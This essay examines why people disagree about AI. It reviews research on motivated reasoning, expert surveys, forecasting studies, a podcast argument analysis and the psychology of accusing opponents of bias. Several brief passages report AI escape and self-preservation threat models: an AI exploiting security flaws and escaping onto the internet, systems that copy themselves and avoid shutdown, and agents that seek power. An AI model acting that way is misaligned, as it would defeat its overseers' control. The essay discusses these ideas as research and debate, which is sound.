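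The passages had no labels, but about nine in ten of the 129 students in the first part of the study recognised the AI's work. In the second part, 204 other students rated the logic of each passage out of 5, giving the AI passage an average of 3.36 and the human one 3.6. Half scored the human passage higher, and 32% scored the AI passage higher. They also answered 23 questions about AI writing in general. Their opinion of AI's logic was a better predictor of which passage they preferred than their opinions of its style, creativity or efficiency. Cun and colleagues concluded that people's beliefs about machine reasoning distort how they perceive the text.

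At most, these opinions are prior beliefs. The study included no question about whether students *wanted* AI to reason badly, so it can't separate a wish from an expectation. The opinions may not even be prior, because students in the first part gave their views of AI writing after rating the passages, and the second questionnaire had a similar format. A student who thought a passage was illogical and guessed that AI had written it might have lowered her opinion of AI.

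Students who preferred the AI passage mistook its invented research for real evidence, so a low opinion of AI would also have been useful. Anyone who knew that chatbots often made up sources would have been right to mark the passage down, but their judgement would have looked like bias in the statistics.

The paper itself also has problems. It reports that students who rated the AI passage higher had a lower average opinion of AI's logic (3.46) than the other students (3.76). This is the opposite of what the paper concludes, unless someone swapped the labels. Its ethics statement names two British universities, although the researchers work in Shenzhen, and refers to a "writer study" that the paper doesn't describe. The study is weak evidence for an effect of prior belief and no evidence for an effect of motive.

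One comparison within the study suggests a simpler source of error. In the first part, students who had a 30-minute lecture on logical argument before reading the passages rated the human passage 0.32 points above the AI one, while students without the lecture rated it 0.64 points above. Nearly all of the difference came from lower ratings of the human passage by students who had the lecture. The students came from different classes, some undergraduate and some master's, so the lecture may not be the cause. But if it was, some of the preference for human writing came from not knowing what a good argument looks like, and a lecture can correct that more easily than it can change what students want to be true.

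One student who had recognised the AI passage admitted, "but I prefer the first one". Cun and colleagues saw this as a sign of inner conflict. The student was also reporting a result that they had not expected and may not have liked.

### Ability and personal treatment

A much larger body of evidence explains reactions to AI without denial or envy. A meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants who compared AI with humans. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises its finding that people tend to prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human.

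Patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI is more accurate, because they feel that their own circumstances need understanding. This explains why the same person might use AI to forecast share prices but refuse to let it diagnose skin cancer. Wanting that understanding is a motive for choosing a doctor, not for believing that the AI is inaccurate. A patient can accept every figure about the AI's accuracy and still choose the doctor, so it is a mistake to treat that choice as denial of what AI can do.

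The meta-analysis doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because it takes people's beliefs about AI's ability as given. Those beliefs could come from experience, old news or a wish to be irreplaceable. People were more favourable to AI in countries with low unemployment, which is consistent with fear for jobs. Aversion was greater in countries with more education, which loosely matches Turing's guess that intellectual people would resist the idea of thinking machines most strongly. But rich and poor countries differ in many ways, and comparing countries doesn't show whether the people within them who dislike AI are the ones with more education or less secure jobs.

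### Reasons to overrate AI

People who gain from AI's success could be biased in its favour. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, but that mistake isn't evidence that anyone wanted AI to be more capable than it is.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains such mistakes with a mathematical model that doesn't assume wishful thinking. Workers in the model know roughly how large or expensive an AI system is, but not how much its size improves its performance at their own task. They estimate this from using it a few times, so some estimates are too high and others too low. Two people could disagree sharply about AI because one had asked it to do something it did well and the other had not. The paper also cites research in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident,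 so using AI doesn't always correct a high opinion of it.

Heavy users tend to think better of AI. In the study by Cun and colleagues, students who used it often rated its logic 3.69 out of 6, compared with 3.49 among occasional users, and also thought it more efficient than occasional users did. They may have learned what it can do, or they may want to justify a habit. The nanotechnology research suggests a third explanation, that people who already like new technology are the first to try it. Critics who tell doubters to use AI more, expecting them to like it as its users do, may be making the same mistake as the researchers who expected familiarity to make everyone like nanotechnology.

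None of these studies included investors or AI company employees. Company leaders have inside knowledge as well as a stake, so the accuracy of their forecasts can't show how the stake alone affects their judgement. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment in which they randomly assign people a bonus that either rises or falls with an AI system's score on a new test. They would then ask everyone to predict the score, with a separate reward for accuracy. A gap between the two groups' predictions would show the effect of wanting AI to succeed or fail. The gap might be small, because the bonus lasts only an afternoon, while an employee can hold shares for years and spend every day among colleagues who also hold them.

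## What divides experts who disagree about AI

Experiments show that wishes can affect judgement, but people may also disagree about AI because they reason from different premises. One researcher may expect machines to improve slowly and another quickly, and each may reason well from that expectation. This explanation is easier to check than one about hidden motives, because people state many of their premises in public.

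Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) checked it in *Why They Disagree* using the Lex Fridman podcast, whose host interviews AI researchers, executives and critics for two or three hours at a time. They analysed the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable.

### How language models took the arguments apart

Language models did most of the analysis. One from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared both summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The three models then used the same process to identify the guests' 1,943 conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five kinds: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal beliefs (that one thing leads to another), values and definitions. They also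 added premises that a guest had not stated but that the argument needed. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one of these unstated premises.

Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. That score may be slightly inflated. The students had already reviewed an earlier version drawn from the same 30 summaries and had reservations about 11 of its 109 arguments, so the researchers may have tuned the models to those summaries.

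Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 were about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. The check found a conflict in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%), while in the rest both speakers could be right.

For each pair in real conflict, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, each kind's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

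| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but only 39% of the premises. Speakers mentioned facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed about them. The thousands of pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so they are not all independent evidence. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, and the pattern held for every kind of premise except definitions, where the difference could be due to chance.

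One objection is that people often leave their values unsaid, so the models might count silence as agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did recover unstated values, and that the same method found disputes about values on other topics. On AI and human relationships, about 30% of root disagreements were about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes AI companions, said that talking to one made users less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said nothing to contradict her figures, but he thought real human contact was better. The reply is fair, although a model can only recover values that the rest of an argument implies.

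### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun's argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. The two appeared in separate episodes.

LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. He thinks engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and then smarter ones, adding safeguards at each step, much as they made turbojets safer by refining them for decades. He also expects many companies to be building AI at once, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He adds that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

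Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a bug for a century or more, while modifying itself and dealing with people who want to misuse it. Companies usually recover from a security failure, but humanity could not recover from one that caused its extinction.

The models found seven contradictions between these arguments, three of them roots:

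- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

The other four questions depend on the first. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about how gradually AI will improve, they should also agree about whether it is more like a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine. Neither man's argument depends on caring less about human survival, and they mostly agree about the present state of AI.

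Koçak and colleagues call the three roots researchable, though this is more true of the first than the third. Researchers can measure how fast AI improves, but they have no record of how people cope with disasters that nobody survives. If the two men had talked to each other, they might also have conceded some points or found new ones to dispute.

Some disagreements are about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen said that arguments that AI could cause human extinction cannot be tested, and that they are contradictory because they require an AI clever enough to destroy the world but foolish enough to follow a rule blindly. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, escapes onto the internet and improves itself unobserved. New data might not settle their dispute unless they first agree on which data count.

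### Motives in the arguments and behind them

Some guests also argued from other people's motives. Six speakers said complacency or denial delays safety work, because people don't feel the danger and researchers avoid unsettling thoughts or keep quiet about them. The models grouped these reasons together, so some of the six may not have accused anyone of denial. One speaker on the other side attributed talk of extinction to status anxiety among prominent men in science. By comparison, 12 speakers argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm or eliminate humanity, and 10 argued that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon.

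Experts who have hours to explain themselves therefore seem to talk mainly about AI. They may make more accusations on social media than in front of a friendly host. The models were told to summarise views about AI, so their summaries may also have left out remarks about opponents.

Koçak and colleagues examine only the reasons people express and make no claim about why anyone holds a premise, which is the study's main limit. LeCun, for example, might expect gradual progress because of what he knows about AI or because he runs an AI company. He would say the same thing on a podcast either way, so what people say may not show whether they disagree because of a motive or a different prior belief.

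Motivated reasoners could also produce the pattern in the table. Kunda says they need a plausible case, which is hard to build against a well-known fact and much easier to build for a forecast about 2040, so their disagreements would also be mostly about the future. The study is better evidence against the idea that one side refuses to accept present facts.

Across all topics, guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions, according to the study's supplement. We would expect this if money affected their judgement, but people who are hopeful about AI are also more likely to choose to work on it.

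### The same view of the present, different expectations

A survey comparing insiders with the public also found that their views diverged over AI's future. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and adults in the United States mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

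Among staff, 91% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed adults expected 28%. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap.

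Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of AI. Among US adults who use it at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Two people can agree about what AI can do in general and still expect different things if it has transformed only one person's job.

Motive could explain the gap too. Employees who own Anthropic shares benefit if AI becomes very powerful, and other workers may prefer to believe that a machine can't replace them. But staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong among the public. This counts against simple wishful thinking, since the staff evidently didn't believe automation would be painless.

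The survey can't show whether employees expect rapid progress because of their experience with AI, because of motives such as owning shares, or because people who already expected it applied to work at Anthropic. Comparing them with outside programmers who use AI as heavily but own no Anthropic shares would help. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it implies that people who know AI best expect the most from it.

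### Unfamiliarity with safety research

Experts may also disagree because some of them don't know the other side's arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked why Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% while LeCun puts it near zero. He surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control.

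People who saw AI as a tool knew less about safety research. One of its basic concepts is instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's argument that almost any goal leads a system to seek resources. In Field's table of results, 63% of respondents had, at most, heard of the term. In his abstract, only 21% had heard of it. The two figures conflict, but either one means that many experts didn't know the concept.

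Field suggests that teaching the basic concepts would help the discussion. Ignorance of them may well lead some experts to dismiss the danger, but others may not have studied them because they already thought the danger was imaginary. Teaching the concepts might not change those experts' minds.

The way Field recruited respondents could also have produced some of the correlation. Only about 10 of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that Field also belonged to. They knew the vocabulary because of their work, and had probably chosen that work because they were already worried. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more willing to reply.

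The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. A sceptic could argue from this that their fear comes from ignorance, but that argument would be no stronger than the one about instrumental convergence. To test whether knowledge changes minds, researchers could teach a full course on safety concepts to randomly chosen experts. Field did give participants a short passage to read, but a few minutes of reading can't replace years of familiarity with the concepts.

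### Eight weeks of argument

If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the two sides should move closer once they had studied each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, the same project in which it paid superforecasters to study the question of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, 11 sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

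The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, while the median concerned participant put in 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
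| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI surpasses humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The estimates hardly converged, and some of the changes had nothing to do with the debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. People who wanted the danger to be real would have had reason to dismiss that good news.

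One of four explanations the institute considered for the remaining gap was that participants had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. It found moderate evidence against this, because both groups had spent many hours on the task and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Unfamiliarity may explain why some of Field's respondents were unworried, but it doesn't explain the sceptics in the institute's study.

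The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. They searched for questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

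Participants on both sides could still say what would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic whose estimate starts at 1% and who thinks some alarming event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly that informative. The most useful questions for sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power, while the concerned group most wanted to know whether research on controlling AI was succeeding.

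The institute found much more support for a third explanation, that the groups had different expectations for the long term. As the table shows, both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century and that it could eventually go very badly. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. As in the podcast study, these disagreements are mostly about forecasts and causes. One sceptic called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes", so that person doesn't seem to have been refusing to think about it.

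The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the results suggested that this is unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. That fits the podcast study, in which pessimistic conclusions relied on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85 against 5.47).

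### What the lack of agreement says about motives

The institute raised the possibility that something other than reasons explained the groups' disagreement, citing Kunda's work on motivated reasoning. It found that members of each group would learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds. This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people trust their peers' reasoning and would assume that peers who changed their minds had learned something important.

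Another reader argued that the concerned group had more reason to be biased. If people who work on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The reader admitted that superforecasters might have some bias too, possibly because of their reputation for resisting dramatic predictions. The project didn't measure any of these motives.

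Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence that people who argue about AI are unusually biased.

### What the institute has found since

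The institute had also run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction in much the same way. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the test results that AI systems went on to achieve.

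This score is for the tournament's superforecasters as a group, so it doesn't measure how well the nine in the collaboration predicted. It also concerns a capability claim, which the sceptics could accept while still believing that killing everyone would be very hard. But it weakens their assumption that the world changes slowly, and therefore their median date of 2450.

The sceptics said in 2023 that theory did not persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 should have raised their estimates at least a little. The institute could check by asking the same 22 people again.

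## How accusations of bias affect a dispute

People who argue about AI in public usually don't have eight weeks and a shared task, as the participants in the 2023 collaboration did, and they often accuse each other of bias early on. Psychologists have studied why people suspect their opponents of bias and how they then act, though mostly in disputes about politics and war.

### Why opponents look biased

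Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, start from naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. Someone with this conviction expects any reasonable person with the same facts to agree. When another person disagrees, the cause seems to be something about that person rather than the facts.

Pronin (2006) writes in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that people may first wonder whether someone who disagrees with them lacks information, and infer bias once they have ruled that out. For example, a lawyer who is impressed by AI may tell a sceptical colleague to try the newest model. If he tries it and is still unconvinced, she may decide that he is in denial.

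People also use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. People who wonder whether they are biased look inward. They usually find only good reasons for their views, because bias is seldom conscious, and they trust this result. But when an opponent reports the same result, they doubt the report and look instead at what the opponent said and stands to gain. Pronin and colleagues call misplaced trust in one's own introspection the introspection illusion.

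On the Hidden Brain podcast episode *Mind Reading 2.0*, Pronin described an experiment in which her team invented California ballot propositions, including one about cargo sizes at the Port of Los Angeles, and told voters which position their party took. The voters wrote down all their thoughts before choosing, and said afterwards that they had judged the issue on its merits. Other participants read those thoughts but ignored them, and believed the voters had simply followed their party.

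The outsiders may have been partly right. *Party over policy* (Cohen, 2003) describes an experiment in which a party's support changed what people thought of a welfare policy. Participants denied that their party had influenced them, but they expected party support to influence other people, especially their ideological adversaries.

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. In one survey, Stanford students rated themselves as less prone than the average American to each of eight biases, such as letting self-interest colour their view of the greater good. Students in a seminar also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, and travellers at San Francisco airport rated themselves as less biased than the other people travelling that day. They can't all be right, since the members of a group can't be less biased, on average, than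 the group as a whole.

Vanity explains some of this, but Pronin and colleagues think it can't explain all of it. People can also exaggerate their own faults when those faults are easy to notice in themselves, as jealousy and procrastination are. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may examine her motives and notice excitement about the work but no thought of the share price. She could be reporting her thoughts accurately and still be biased.

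According to Pronin, people tend to regard personal experience as enlightening when it has shaped their own side's views and as a source of bias when it has shaped the other side's. People who share a researcher's alarm about AI can therefore see her years at an AI company as a source of expertise, while people who don't share it can see them as indoctrination.

### Crediting one's own side with better motives

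People also tend to think that their opponents' motives are worse than their own. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. In the first study, according to The Week's *Love and hate in Israel and Palestine*, 285 Americans used seven-point scales to rate how much either their own party or the other one was motivated by love (empathy, compassion and kindness) and by hate (dislike, indifference and hatred).

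Across the studies, people thought their own side acted more from love of their group than from hatred of its rivals, and that the other side acted more from hatred than from love. This is called motive attribution asymmetry, and Waytz and colleagues found no difference in how strongly Democrats and Republicans showed it.

One likely reason is that people see members of their own group caring for each other but see their rivals only "during moments of heated conflict" (Boston College, *BC psychologist points to motive attribution as prime factor*). Similarly, an AI safety researcher may see colleagues stay late to finish a test but meet critics of the field only when they post hostile replies.

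Waytz and colleagues found that the asymmetry made people less willing to negotiate or vote for a compromise. The researchers could correct it by paying people to be accurate about the other side. The payment gave people no new information, so they must know more about their rivals' motives than they usually bother to use.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, repeated the American part of this work with 635 people and then with another 641, 500 of whom answered again three months later. They subtracted each person's hate rating from their love rating. Whether people were rating their own party or the other one explained 26% of the variation in this score in both samples and 32% three months later, which are large effects for psychology.

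People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but they did not judge their own party's motives more kindly. Hughes and Stewart measured how threatened people felt but did not try to change it, so they can't tell whether feeling threatened makes people think worse of their rivals or the reverse. They also didn't register their analysis plan in advance.

Few people who disagree about AI think their opponents hate them. A closer parallel is "we want to cure diseases, and they want to protect their jobs", or "we want to protect the public, and they want to get rich". The asymmetry may be weaker in the AI dispute, because the groups in these studies have been in conflict for generations, while the AI camps are recent and overlap.

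### From suspicion to conflict

In *When disagreement gets ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) tested whether thinking badly of an opponent makes a dispute worse. They proposed a "bias-perception conflict spiral", in which people who disagree see each other as biased and therefore treat each other more aggressively. The aggression then makes each of them look more biased to the other.

Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes experiments in which participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Whether her position was moderate or extreme made no significant difference, so being moderate may not protect anyone from accusations of bias.

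This is somewhat reasonable, because anyone who is sure that a claim is false has some reason to think that something misled the people who believe it. But a reader whose only evidence of the president's bias is the disagreement itself breaks Christensen's rule.

Kennedy and Pronin then found that participants favoured a more hostile approach to people they disagreed with. The researchers attributed this to how biased participants thought those people were, based on a statistical analysis. That analysis alone can't establish the cause, since someone who already wants a fight may look for reasons to call the opponent biased.

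To deal with this problem, the researchers varied how biased an opponent seemed. They asked people how they would respond to a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about, and gave them a psychological profile that made the senator seem either prone to bias or relatively objective. Nearly everyone preferred to cooperate, for example by listening carefully to each point. But people who thought the senator was biased had a much weaker preference for cooperation and were more willing to attack the senator's credibility.

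The last step in the spiral is the reaction of the person being attacked. Participants thought an opponent who competed was more biased than one who cooperated. When the opponent competed, they also had less hope of resolving the disagreement peacefully and were more inclined to respond aggressively.

In one experiment Pronin reports, people led to see suicide terrorists as biased favoured bombing them, while people led to see them as objective favoured negotiation. In another, negotiators who thought their opponent was biased took a more competitive stance even when it left them worse off. She argues that people see no point in reasoning with someone they think won't respond to reasons. This makes it hard to reach an agreement "or even to sit down at the table and talk", she told Princeton Alumni Weekly in *Psychology*.

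There is less evidence for the whole spiral than for its separate links. Kennedy and Pronin tested the links separately, and participants in the senator experiment only said what they would do. In a real dispute, people can also apologise, lose interest or move on to another argument. Experiments and long-term studies of escalating conflict between groups are rare, according to the Danish study *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*. Hughes and Stewart repeated the research on love and hate but did not repeat the research on the spiral.

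Partisan spectators can also escalate a dispute and draw in many others by passing on biased accounts of it. Lee (2014) showed how this can happen in an experiment where people passed an account of a dispute from one to the next, as in the game of telephone. People who repost an argument about AI with a scornful comment may be doing the same thing.

### How an argument about AI loses its subject

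The following exchange is invented, but people have made moves like these in public.

Nina, who runs a software company, says that AI can now translate a contract as well as a professional can. Omar, a translator, says it can't, because he has seen it get an important clause wrong. They disagree about what AI can do, and they could settle it by asking a lawyer to grade 20 translations without knowing which ones the machine wrote.

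Nina asks whether Omar has tried a recent model, and he says he used one last week. She can no longer blame his view on ignorance, so she tells him he is in denial about his job, much as Rosenberg and Mounk said of doubters in general. Omar answers that calling people denialists is a way to sell software.

Omar considers this a fair reply to an insult, but Nina thinks he has dodged the question, as she would expect from a man in denial, and she tells him so. Omar notices that she has stopped defending her claim about contracts and concludes that she never had any evidence for it. Their followers join in. The argument is now about Omar's fear and Nina's revenue, and nobody mentions the 20 translations.

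Both suspicions could be partly right, since Omar's and Nina's livelihoods depend on the answer. But Omar was evasive because Nina had insulted him, and she took his evasiveness as proof of her accusation. He made the same mistake when Nina dropped her claim, which she did because he had accused her of selling something.

The argument between Mounk and deBoer similarly shifted from what AI could do to whether Mounk used it to write his articles. It stopped escalating because deBoer added a correction.

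### Why "you are in denial" is hard to answer

If Omar says he is not in denial, Nina can treat this as a symptom, and if he offers more reasons, she can call them rationalisations. As in the grief model, he can show that he has recovered only by agreeing with her.

Suppose 95% of people in denial and 95% of people with ordinary doubts would reject the diagnosis. Omar's protest is then equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Nina is wrong to count the protest as confirmation. Omar would also be wrong to think it clears him. He has looked inward and found no denial, but he would probably have found none even if he were in denial.

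The accusation "You're only saying that to sell software" is hard to answer for the same reason, because an honest enthusiast and a cynical salesman would both insist that they meant what they said. But if Omar means that she is lying, private messages could show it.

Omar would do better to talk about contracts than about himself. He could promise to change his mind if the lawyer graded the machine's translations as highly as his own. If the lawyer did and Omar then found a new objection to the test, Nina would have some evidence of denial. She should also be able to say in advance how an honest doubter would behave differently from one in denial, because otherwise she couldn't tell from any of Omar's replies which he is.

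### The case for speaking up

It can still be right to mention bias. Someone who thinks motivated reasoning explains much of a dispute but doesn't say so gives listeners a misleading picture. A rule against mentioning people's interests would also mostly protect the people with the most at stake.

An opponent can also be right about a bias that the biased person can't see. Pronin and colleagues describe research by Epley and Dunning in which students predicted what they and other students would do in situations such as a charity flower sale. The students expected self-interest to affect other people's decisions considerably but their own very little. They were generally right about other people's decisions but underestimated how much self-interest would affect their own.

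But people sometimes overestimate other people's self-interest. In experiments by Miller and Ratner, students thought that payment would affect whether their peers gave blood, although it made no difference to the students' own plans. In another study, workers thought that their colleagues worked mainly for money, but that they themselves worked for things like the chance to learn new skills. The suspicion that an AI developer believes in the technology because of her salary is the kind of guess that people tend to make too readily.

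An accusation of bias might help bystanders even if it only angers its target, but this is a better argument for stating a fact than for diagnosing a motive. Bystanders can check a claim such as "She owns shares in the company" and decide how much it matters. To accept "She can't face the truth", they have to trust the accuser's ability to read her mind, and the accuser may well have a stake in the dispute too.

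Some people hope that treating bias as universal will make everyone kinder, and PauseAI asks activists to be patient with people in denial for this reason. Pronin has found that teaching people the names of biases doesn't help, because they apply the names to other people's behaviour. When she and Matthew Kugler instead taught people how much of human judgement happens outside awareness, those people no longer claimed to be less biased than others.

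That is encouraging, but it may not make disputes less hostile. A person who thinks "we are both biased" still thinks the opponent is biased, and that belief made people more aggressive toward the senator. The teaching experiment measured how people rated themselves and others, not how they treated someone they disagreed with.

### Better ways to raise a suspicion

An accusation of bias should be less insulting if people begin with their own side's motives, because it then doesn't imply that only the opponent is biased. Kumar and colleagues did something similar when they wrote that AI executives had probably fallen for their own hype and that critics had done the same.

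Admitting that the other side has a point can be hard in the middle of a dispute. Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010) propose that doing so threatens a person's sense of being good and may lead their own group to reject them. An admission can also become a mere preface to criticism of the other side. In one online discussion, someone who worries about AI risk suggested always mentioning one's own side's motives, and listed group loyalty and the wish to be proved right. The same person then argued that motives push people harder, on average, toward dismissing the danger. That could be true, but people on the other side may remember only that argument.

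Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it either. In *I AM Being Fair*, Frantz (2006) studied how liking someone affects people's judgement of a conflict. Participants showed the bias but said that liking had not influenced them. In another study, Frantz explained the bias to people and asked them to correct for it, but they failed. Naming one's own motives may therefore improve the tone of an argument more than its reasoning.

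Another practice is to restate an opponent's argument until the opponent accepts the restatement as fair. This helps with a different problem, because people often misjudge what their opponents think. In two studies on abortion and politics, *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* found that partisans exaggerated how far apart they were. *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action* (Sherman, Nelson and Ross, 2003) found that opponents in the affirmative action debate were more alike than they thought. According to Pronin, partisans who saw their opponents' real answers became more interested in negotiating than those who relied on assumptions.

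Those participants read their opponents' views but did not have to restate them, so the evidence for restating is indirect. Still, the evidence suggests why the opponent's approval matters. In an experiment about sharing a common resource, people who thought about how self-interest might tempt others acted more selfishly themselves. Trying to imagine an opponent's point of view can therefore backfire if it brings greed to mind.

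Nina might restate Omar's view as "I'm afraid of losing my work". He would reject that, and might say that one bad clause can cost a client more than the whole translation, and that the machine doesn't flag uncertain translations. She could test those claims. Learning his real objection might also help her change his mind. In *Political Polarization*, a review of psychological research, Robbennolt argues that people who understand their opponents better are more persuasive.

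The 2023 adversarial collaboration is the closest thing to a trial of this practice in a dispute about AI. Its participants understood each other's arguments and still disagreed, as reasonable people can. The project had no comparison group that argued without such preparation, so it can't show whether the preparation made people more civil or improved their reasoning.

Little and Nunnari's experiment on ballot proposals gives some indirect support for swapping sides. Arguing for a proposal made people more likely to say they would vote for it, so arguing for the other side might undo some of the bias that comes from arguing for one's own. But each person in the experiment argued for only one side, and the proposals had nothing to do with AI. Arguing a case also drew people toward it whether or not it was the better one, so a critic who defended AI companies as an exercise might end up with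 a milder opinion for no good reason.

Opponents can also agree in advance on what result would change each person's mind. Because they commit before they know which answer will suit them, their motives have less influence on how they interpret it. The 2023 collaboration tried this on AI, but even one of its best questions was expected to close very little of the gap between the two sides. The method should work better for capability claims, because Nina and Omar could have their answer within a week, while the worst predictions about AI may take decades to test.

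People could test their theories about motives in a similar way. Before calling translators frightened, Nina could write down how she thinks ten of them would answer a question about AI, then ask them and count how many she got right. A small bet might help, because research by Waytz and colleagues found that payment made people more accurate about their rivals.

If Nina still suspects that Omar is biased, she can ask about a particular step in his reasoning. Suppose he rejects the lawyer's grades because 20 contracts are too few. She could ask whether he would have said the same if the machine had lost. He can answer that without defending his character. If he had said the week before that 20 contracts were plenty, he would have to explain the inconsistency.
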